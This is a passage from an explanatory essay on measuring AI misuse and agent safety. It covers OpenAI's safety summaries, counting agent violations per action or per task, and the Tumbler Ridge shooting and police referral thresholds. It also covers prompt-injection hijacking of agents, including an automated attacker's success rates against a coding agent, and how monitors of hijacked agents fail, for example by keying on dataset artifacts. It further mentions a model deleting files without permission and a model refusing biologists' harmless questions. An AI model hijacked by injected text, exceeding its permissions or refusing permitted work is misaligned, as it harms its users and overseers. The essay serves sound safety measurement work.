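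The method also assumes that an account's history belongs to one person, which isn't true of a reseller's account. And if a third party takes control of a user's agent, the account's history may contain nothing suspicious before that.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI has begun to give the model some of the context a labeller would need. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

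For example, on Monday a user might hint at wanting to hurt someone, and on Wednesday the user might ask an ordinary-looking question about that person's routine. Without a note from Monday's conversation, Wednesday's looks harmless. OpenAI tested its changes across separate conversations and within a single long one.

| Test | Improvement, harm to others | Improvement, suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
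| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 39% |
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |

These figures describe how much more often the model gave the intended safe response. They don't measure prevalence, because OpenAI wrote the test conversations to imitate high-risk situations and chose difficult ones. Suppose the share of safe responses rose from 50% to 76%, an improvement of 52%. If one real conversation in 10,000 were of this kind, unsafe responses would fall from 0.005% of all conversations to 0.0024%. If one in a million were of this kind, both rates would be 100 times lower, but the improvement would still be 52%.

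OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the change. If the 52% is a relative increase, the model responded safely in at most 66% of the test cases before the change, since the new rate cannot exceed 100%. In that case, at least a third of its earlier responses fell short, though the test was designed to provoke failures.

The summaries can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages don't show how many summaries contained a serious mistake. A false summary of a user's intentions could affect later conversations for as long as OpenAI kept it, and a labeller who relied on it would repeat the error. But if OpenAI deletes a summary before a labeller sees the conversation, the labeller may mark a cautious answer as an unjustified refusal.

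### Counting actions or tasks

The choice of unit matters even more with agents. An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may make hundreds of tool calls, such as opening a page, running code or sending an email. If a task has 200 tool calls and one of them is forbidden, the violation rate is 0.5% by tool call and 100% by task.

More harmless activity lowers the rate per action, as it does the rate per message. If the agent checks its work more often and makes 400 calls, the rate falls to 0.25%, even though the agent took the same single forbidden action.

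A company may not be able to choose its unit of measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic had no reliable way to group these calls into tasks, so the study treats each call separately. Tasks with many calls are therefore over-represented. If 900 tasks have ten calls each and 100 tasks have 200 each, the longer tasks make up 10% of all tasks but 69% of the calls.

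The study found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions are legitimate, but a low rate per action can become a high rate per task. If these actions were spread randomly across calls, a task with 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and Anthropic would need to link the calls from each task to find out. It can do this in its own coding agent, Claude Code, but those tasks are overwhelmingly software engineering.

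Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives the results of one test both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts to hijack a coding agent in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 scenarios. With extra safeguards, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 scenarios. The safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt by 78%, but left only 13 more scenarios without a successful attack.

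The rate by attempt is more relevant to a user who comes across one malicious web page, while the rate by scenario is more relevant to a company facing an attacker who keeps trying. Neither rate is an estimate of how often hijacking happens in real use. Anthropic deliberately made the test hard by letting the attacker train on the same scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do.

### Who broke the rule

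When a chatbot user asks for a phishing email, there is little doubt about who is misusing the service. A forbidden action by an agent can have three different origins:

- The user asked for it, for example by telling the agent to post fake reviews.
- A third party hijacked the agent by placing instructions in something it read, such as an email or a web page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.
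- The model did it without anyone asking, for example by deleting files it had no permission to touch.

Only the user's request and the hijacking are misuse, because in both cases a person is using the service for a forbidden purpose. The unprompted deletion is a failure of the model. It may be just as harmful, but banning people will not prevent it, and including it in a misuse rate would overstate how often people misuse the service.

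The user of a hijacked agent is usually a victim. If the company suspends that user's account, a reviewer who checks only whether the agent broke a rule will mark the suspension as correct, and the company's measured precision will count it as correct even though it penalized the wrong person.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that a monitor should watch what the agent does, regardless of where the danger came from. This is sensible for stopping an action in time. But to measure misuse, someone also has to establish where the danger came from, using the user's instructions and everything the agent read. Some cases will remain unclear. For example, if a user tells an agent to do whatever it takes to win customers and it posts fake reviews, the user and the model are both partly responsible.

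### How well detectors find hijacked agents

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitoring agents that operate a computer was substantially harder for language models than monitoring chatbots. Tests can understate this difficulty because attacks make up a far larger share of tests than of ordinary traffic.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two sets of recorded runs. The larger set, *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), contains 12,536 artificial runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. It has labels for all 71,024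 steps and includes two kinds of run that a detector might easily mistake for a successful hijack.

The next table shows how often one of the simpler detectors flagged each kind. This detector counts which tools the agent used and looks at ten other features, such as the number of steps, but doesn't read the text.

| Kind of run | Number in AgentDrift | Share flagged in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hijack | 5,536 | 77% |
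| Ordinary harmless run | 4,000 | 12% |
| Harmless run that looks suspicious | 1,500 | 39% |
| Hijack attempt that the agent resisted | 1,500 | 22% |

The detector had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC compares one run of each kind, it doesn't depend on how rare attacks are.

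Precision does not. The table applies the base-rate formula to this detector and to a better one, a small neural network that reads the tool calls in order and has an AUROC of 0.936.

| Share of runs attacked | Precision, simpler detector | Precision, sequence detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 31% | 63% |
| 2% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

The simpler detector raises about 12 false alerts for every correct one when 2% of runs are hijacked, and about 250 when 0.1% are. The sequence detector triples precision at 2%, but finds only 68% of the hijacks, compared with 77% for the simpler detector. Nobody has published the real share of hijacked runs, so it is unclear which row is closest to ordinary use.

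The choice of harmless runs changes precision almost as much. In the test, 27% of the harmless runs looked suspicious. *DriftNet* (2026), by the two researchers who built AgentDrift, gives the example of an agent handling a genuine security warning in a user's inbox. At an attack rate of 2%, the simpler detector's precision was 7.6% with this mixture, 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only suspicious-looking ones. A company whose customers work in security could therefore get a third of the precision another company gets from the same detector, even if attacks are equally common at both.

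These suspicious-looking runs also cause label errors. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used an AI model to screen their labels and found that it misjudged such runs too, so they checked 1,200 runs by hand.

Abbasi and colleagues left resisted attacks out of these precision figures. Flagging a resisted attack is correct if the company is counting attempts, but a false alarm if it is counting successful hijacks. If resisted attacks were ten times as common as successful ones, the simpler detector would flag nearly three resisted attacks for every successful hijack it found.

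Two detectors were nearly perfect on AgentDrift. One converted the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, and had an AUROC of 0.998. The other looked for telltale words in the text of each run, and had an AUROC of 0.999 with no false alerts on 825 harmless runs. Even so, its precision at an attack rate of 0.1% could be anywhere from about 15% to 100%. The larger problem is that this word-based detector relied on patterns left by the way the researchers generated the data. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless runs and 5% of attacked ones. On the second dataset, AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing, and the other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better.

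AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither dataset, did generalize. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, but its precision at an attack rate of 2% would be only about 10%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift.

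The study covers a few simple detectors and one released monitor, so it doesn't show that the systems AI companies use are this imprecise.

### What an agent metric has to state

A figure for agents would be usable only if readers knew the unit counted, who caused the forbidden action, what the outcome was (such as a payment sent or a file deleted), and whether the agent completed the action or was stopped. The table shows a month of invented figures for a service with 100,000 agent tasks and 2 million tool calls, assuming at most one forbidden action per task.

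| Origin | Tasks affected | Model refused or ignored it | Safeguard stopped it | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 500 | 440 | 45 | 15 |
| Third party | 200 | 180 | 12 | 8 |
| Model itself | 20 | – | 10 | 10 |

From this table, the company could report that 0.7% of tasks involved attempted misuse, that 0.023% involved completed misuse, or that about 0.001% of actions were completed misuse. All three figures are correct, and the highest is about 600 times the lowest. If the company also counted the model's own violations, the share of tasks with a completed forbidden action would rise to 0.033%.

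Whether a safeguard stopped an action depends on when it intervened. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the step that carries out the overall goal. An alert after an agent has sent private data to a stranger may help an investigation, but it cannot undo the disclosure. Abbasi and colleagues scored only finished runs, so their recall figures show the share of hijacks a detector would find afterwards, not the share it would prevent.

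In its study of tool calls, Anthropic could not tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered had taken place, and it believed many apparent data thefts were tests. Counting all of these actions as completed would exaggerate the harm, and leaving them out could hide some of it. A separate column for unknown outcomes would let readers see how much the rate depends on them.

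## Rare misuse with severe consequences

Measuring prevalence assumes that violations are common enough to turn up in a sample and similar enough to add together. These assumptions are reasonable for spam or nudity, but not for the use of a chatbot to plan a mass shooting or develop a biological weapon. Such cases are extremely rare, and a single one can do more harm than a million spam messages.

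### The rule of three

When a company labels a random sample and finds no violations, its estimate of the rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random items contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as

3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a service with a billion messages a day.

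| Messages labelled, with no violation found | Highest plausible rate | Highest plausible number of cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last row would mean labelling every message for three days.

The 3,000 cases in the second row are an upper limit, and the real number may be zero. A company with a million clean labels cannot tell whether it has 3,000 cases or none, or whether its safeguards have improved. If cases fell from 1,000 a day to 100, a sample of a million could contain none either before the change (a 37% chance) or after it (a 90% chance).

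The rule also assumes that the labeller recognises every violation. If it recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6,000 a day.

Sampling more heavily from messages with high risk scores helps only with violations that score high. Suppose 1% of messages score high, and the company labels 500,000 messages from that group and 500,000 from the rest without finding a violation. It can then conclude that the high-scoring messages contain at most about 60 violations a day, but the rest could still contain up to about 5,900.

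### How a single rate hides severity

Suppose 0.1% of the billion daily messages break some rule, and one message in 100 million asks for help that could lead to a catastrophe. Of the million violations a day, 900,000 are spam, 99,990 are requests for phishing emails and ten are potentially catastrophic requests. If the company prevented all ten, prevalence would fall from 0.1% to 0.099999%. Preventing 1% of the spam would lower it 900 times as much. If spam fell by 1% while potentially catastrophic requests doubled, prevalence would still fall.

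One remedy is to weight each violation by its severity:

harm index = Σ(weight × number of violations)

If a spam request has a weight of 1 and a phishing request a weight of 10, those two categories add about 1.9 million points to the index. The share from the ten catastrophic requests then depends only on their weight.

| Weight of a catastrophic request | Share of the index from catastrophic requests |
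|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 34% |
| 10 million | 98% |

Such weights are judgements, which is the usual objection to them and much the same reason Facebook gave in 2019 for not building a severity scale. A company could also choose weights that make its results look better. But using an unweighted rate is a judgement too, since it means counting help with a biological weapon the same as a spam message. A company that published its weights would at least let readers substitute their own.

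In practice, weighting also magnifies the uncertainty about rare cases. The company in the example would not know that there were ten catastrophic requests. If it labeled a million requests and found no catastrophic ones, it would know only that there were probably no more than 3,000 in total. At a weight of 100,000, the index could be anywhere from 1.9 million to about 302 million, which is too wide a range for tracking progress.

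Reporting each category separately avoids the need for a common scale. Meta reports prevalence this way, and OpenAI publishes a separate count of its child-safety reports. The categories have to be narrow, because a single figure for violence would combine angry jokes with plans for a massacre. For the rarest categories, a count of known cases is more informative than a rate, but small counts vary a lot by chance. If a company knew of four cases one year and eight the next, a difference at least that large would arise about 39% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

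### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother, five students and an educator, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

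O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. In June 2025, an automated system detected the shooter's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company had a system for finding banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the police released the shooter's name. It then reported that account to the police.

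The table shows how the two accounts would have affected the usual metrics.

| Metric | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Proactive rate | Counted as a success | Not counted unless OpenAI acted on it |
| Precision | Correct ban | Not counted unless OpenAI acted on it |
| Recall | Violation found | Violation missed, if no system flagged it |
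| Appeal overturn rate | Not counted unless the user appealed | Not counted |

Even a day of heavy use by this user would have barely changed prevalence. If 100 of the user's messages broke a rule on a day when ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages, a random sample of one million would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

By the usual metrics, OpenAI handled the first account successfully, because its software found a real violation without a user report and the ban was correct. These metrics don't cover the decision not to call the police, and they don't link the two accounts, because they count accounts and messages rather than people.

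OpenAI could ask outside specialists to recheck a random sample of accounts that it had banned for violence but not referred. The specialists could show how consistently OpenAI applied its referral threshold and how many more referrals a lower one would produce, though they could not determine which users would have become violent.

Much about the case remains in dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes a lawsuit in which the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected such a recommendation. 정's (2026) South Korean legal column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, notes that OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. The column also cautions that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether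 a referral would have prevented the attack.

In September 2026, the US magazine Mother Jones published the first account of what the chats contained. Its reporter, Mark Follman, told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history of both accounts. He reported that ChatGPT sometimes refused the shooter's violent requests and sometimes answered them. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to the Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account but had received no answer by late September. The answer would show whether the failure was in detection, because no system flagged the account, or in review, after one did.

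In November, another media report alleged that ChatGPT had also given the shooter advice about weapons accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to judge the risk imminent and credible. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds.

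OpenAI had begun work on the criteria with outside experts several months before the letter, and therefore before the shooting. In the letter, O'Leary does not mention rechecking accounts that reviewers had assessed under the old criteria. Rechecking such accounts would be sensible whenever a company lowers its threshold, because the people behind them may still be dangerous.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police. OpenAI also described its procedure in more detail that month. Reviewers pass on cases that suggest serious real-world harm for deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria.

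More changes followed in October. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no number of users or conversations, and no count of arrests or charges. As with child-safety reports, a rise in the total would not show that more users were planning violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not said which figures it will include.

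Courts and lawmakers may force further changes. Victims, families and others affected by the shooting have filed 37 lawsuits, in addition to British Columbia's, according to 정's column. The province wants OpenAI to repay public costs and wants the court to order changes in how the company handles violent conversations. British Columbia's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

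### How low should the referral threshold be?

Very few of the many people who write about violence go on to commit it. If a company responds to a case like Tumbler Ridge by lowering its threshold for referrals, most of the additional people it refers will be harmless.

Suppose 100 people a year discuss an attack with a chatbot before carrying it out. The strict threshold in the table produces 800 referrals a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The other figures are invented.

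| Threshold | People referred | Future attackers among them | Share of attackers referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 800 | 40 | 40% | 5% |
| Loose | 20,000 | 80 | 80% | 0.4% |

With the looser threshold, the police hear about 40 more attackers and 19,160 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 479 harmless people for each additional attacker. If the police stop only one in five of the attackers they hear about, that rises to about 2,400 harmless people for each additional attack prevented.

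Whether this is acceptable depends mainly on what the police do with a referral. Many people would accept a few thousand brief, polite visits to prevent a massacre, but far fewer would accept thousands of armed raids. A company controls who it refers but not how the police respond, which may vary greatly between countries.

*The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post, describes how Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police in August 2026 over an alleged threat to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him.

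Rijo describes a harsher outcome in Brazil. OpenAI passed information about a farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. They arrested him and accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked context that a careful labeller would want. OpenAI linked to a report of this case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots.

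Such cases also show why the precision of referrals is hard to measure. If the police talk to someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have been dangerous. A company could ask the police whether they found a weapon or other evidence of a plan, but the answer would settle only some cases.

In the Al Jazeera article, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez argues that current AI models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. A system with a low threshold could wrongly flag a novelist working out a murder plot. Human review reduces such mistakes, but the June 2025 decision shows that reviewers can also underestimate a real threat.

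Even if every referral were accurate, lower thresholds would reduce privacy, because to find more dangerous users a company has to search more private chats and have people read more of them. Jenin Younes, a US civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", though she acknowledged that AI could make mass killings easier. Her objection applies most strongly to a legal duty for companies that don't already screen chats, and less to OpenAI, whose reviewers had already read the conversations in question. A low threshold could also discourage people with violent thoughts from discussing them with a chatbot that might direct them to help.

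정 describes conflicting legal risks that could affect measurement. A company may face a negligence claim if it fails to report a danger and a privacy claim if it reports a user. It may also bear more responsibility if it monitors chats than if it doesn't. If courts held companies liable only for dangers they had found, companies would have an incentive to look for fewer.

### Tests before release

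In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged the limits of sampling when it published its estimates of users at risk. Because the relevant conversations are so rare, it measures real use and also tests its models before release on conversations chosen as likely to produce bad answers. It warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

OpenAI published results from both methods for an update to GPT-5, so the methods can be compared. The results cover mental health and emotional reliance rather than misuse, but the measurement problem is the same.

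| Subject | Undesired answers in the test, before and after | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% and 3% | 94% | About 80% |

Both methods showed a large improvement in all three areas, but the size of the improvement differed between them, most of all for psychosis and similar symptoms (89% in the test and 65% in real traffic). A test of hard cases can show that one model is safer than another on those cases, but not how often users receive a bad answer.

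For severe misuse, testers often want to know whether the model can help at all. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) explain in *The PPOu Framework* that a red team needs to get a model to help with a dangerous task only once to show that such help is possible. If the team fails, the model may still be capable, because a better prompt, additional tools or more attempts might have succeeded.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest two ways to make a negative result more convincing. Testers can train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task. If the copy still fails, the ordinary version is unlikely to succeed. Testers can also add a safety margin by treating a model that comes close to a dangerous ability as if it already had that ability.

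Outsiders can run tests on a live service too. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described a test of the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. The testers had planted the cases, so they knew how many alerts to expect, a number that live recall estimates usually lack.

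By the rule of three, no alerts from 13 accounts would mean that the system catches at most about 23% of such cases. That calculation treats the accounts as independent tests, but the alerts may have failed for the same reason each time, such as the accounts being new. The result is strong evidence that the alerts can miss obvious cases, though it doesn't show how many real teenagers are in that situation.

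*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a broader test by the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 terrorist attack on Muslim worshippers in New Zealand. The foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they would radicalise a user with a grievance. Giving every chatbot the same test makes them easier to compare than the companies' own figures do, but again does not measure how many users bring such grievances to them.

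### Estimating the probability of a rare answer

Ordinary tests, like ordinary sampling, may miss a dangerous answer that the model gives once in a million attempts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that physicists use to study rare events in molecules and other physical systems.

The central idea is importance sampling, which resembles Pinterest's use of risk scores but changes what the model writes instead of which items reviewers see:

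1. The researchers choose a score for the property they are interested in.
2. They sample from an altered version of the model's output in which answers with extreme scores are more common.
3. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version.
4. The average weight of the rare answers, counting every other answer as zero, is an estimate of how often the original model produces them.

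Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million, and the altered version raises this to one in 100. Among 10,000 samples from the altered version, about 100 will be the rare answer. If each of these has a weight of 1/10,000, the estimate is 100 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, with a margin of error of about 20%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million samples to be as accurate.

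Producing the altered samples is the hard part. Dorman and colleagues start with a complete text, cut it at some point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new ending according to a rule that favours the rare property. They repeat this many times and combine samples with different degrees of alteration, which lets them study texts the model would almost never write by itself.

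The method was demonstrated on a very small model that writes children's stories. One example was estimating how often the model produces text that is very hard to read, which a readability formula can score automatically. Nobody has an equally simple formula for whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, and large commercial models are much more expensive to sample.

Dorman and colleagues also describe earlier work by Jones and colleagues, who used a small set of test prompts to predict how often Claude models would produce rare outputs across a much larger set. Importance sampling could supply accurate estimates for a few prompts, and this kind of extrapolation could then extend them to many.

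Neither approach can predict what users will do. If a dangerous request has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer and 100 people a day send it, the model will give such an answer about once in 27 years. If one attacker sends it 100,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is almost 10%. The risk also rises as soon as someone discovers a wording that works more often.

### Investigations and incident reviews

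An investigation starts with a suspicious account, post or tip and follows the people behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how a single ChatGPT account, whose user was linked to Chinese law enforcement, exposed a large covert influence operation. In a prevalence estimate, that account would have been one among hundreds of millions.

Investigators can also use evidence from outside the service. OpenAI found that the people it investigates rarely use only one platform, and that some use several AI models for different parts of their work. A company would not learn this from a sample of its own messages.

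A large operation may do little harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a false front of copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. The campaign appeared to reach relatively small audiences. An investigation can reveal such methods, motives and effects, as well as types of misuse that no classifier is yet built to detect.

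Published investigations cannot show how common severe misuse is. If a company publishes 10 investigations one year and 20 the next, it may have faced more misuse or hired more investigators. Investigators also find mainly what they look for, and the most careful offenders are the least likely to appear in their reports.

After something goes wrong, an incident review traces how each stage of the system contributed. For Tumbler Ridge, a full review would establish what the reviewers saw in June 2025, who decided against a referral and why the second account went unnoticed. Reviews are the best way to find failures that no metric covers, such as a poor decision made after a correct flag and before a correct ban.

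Hindsight is the main danger in reviewing such cases. Reviewers who know that a user later killed eight people will find warning signs in chats that looked ambiguous at the time. To judge whether the threshold was wrong, they would also need to read similar chats by users who never hurt anyone, ideally without knowing which chats came from users who did.

Companies have begun to publish incidents caused by model failures rather than misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six in which its models had behaved in unintended ways, and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A similar process for misuse could also collect near misses, such as a dangerous user whom a reviewer spotted only by luck. The number of reports would depend on how willing staff were to file them, so a rise could be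 a good sign if it meant that staff had become more willing to report.

### Current harm and possible disasters

Trust and safety teams mostly ask how much harm a service causes now and whether that harm is falling, while researchers who study extreme risks mostly ask whether the service could contribute to a disaster at all. Evidence that answers one question may be almost useless for answering the other.

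Goldstein and Sastry make a similar distinction in their framework for judging how likely a particular misuse is. They ask whether a system can serve a harmful purpose at all ("plausibility"), how well it does so ("performance"), and whether people use it that way in practice ("observed use"). They list trust and safety monitoring as a source of evidence on observed use, and red-teaming as a source on plausibility. Performance affects whether a plausible misuse occurs in practice, because criminals have little reason to use a chatbot that works worse than their existing methods.

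The case for concentrating on current harm is that its victims are real and a company can check whether its safeguards help them. A skilled tester can get almost any model to do something forbidden, so a list of possible misuses is a poor guide to where a company should spend its money. Marsh made this point about prompts that nobody would type, and Narayanan and Kapoor made it about laboratory tests in general. Concentrating on possible misuse also creates problems for ordinary users, as when Claude Fable 5 would not answer biologists' harmless questions.

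Possible disasters are worth studying because a record without any is weak evidence of safety. The rule of three applies to years as well as messages, so if a service has run for four years without contributing to a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as three in four years, or one every 16 months. Even that limit assumes constant risk, and each new model may be able to help an attacker more than the last.

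Dorman and colleagues warn that events too unlikely to appear in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency once a model is in wide use. A company cannot wait for a catastrophe before adjusting its thresholds, as it can wait for some spam to get through.

Goldstein and Sastry see value in both testing whether a misuse is plausible and observing actual use. A company can test for plausibility before release, before anyone has been harmed, while observed use shows what people actually attempt. They add that people who misuse AI try to hide it, so a company should not take a lack of observed cases as proof that none exist.

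How much weight to give capability and prevalence depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model that can help with biological weapons has to rely mainly on what the model can do, since there is no record of use yet. Once a model is in service, prevalence is the better guide for dividing staff between phishing and harassment.

Mass shootings fall between these two situations. They are clearly possible, but too rare for a random sample of chats to measure. A company can still improve how it handles each case it finds, and it can use known cases to help decide what to test next. After Tumbler Ridge, for example, a company could test whether a person it has banned for violence can open a second account and continue unnoticed.
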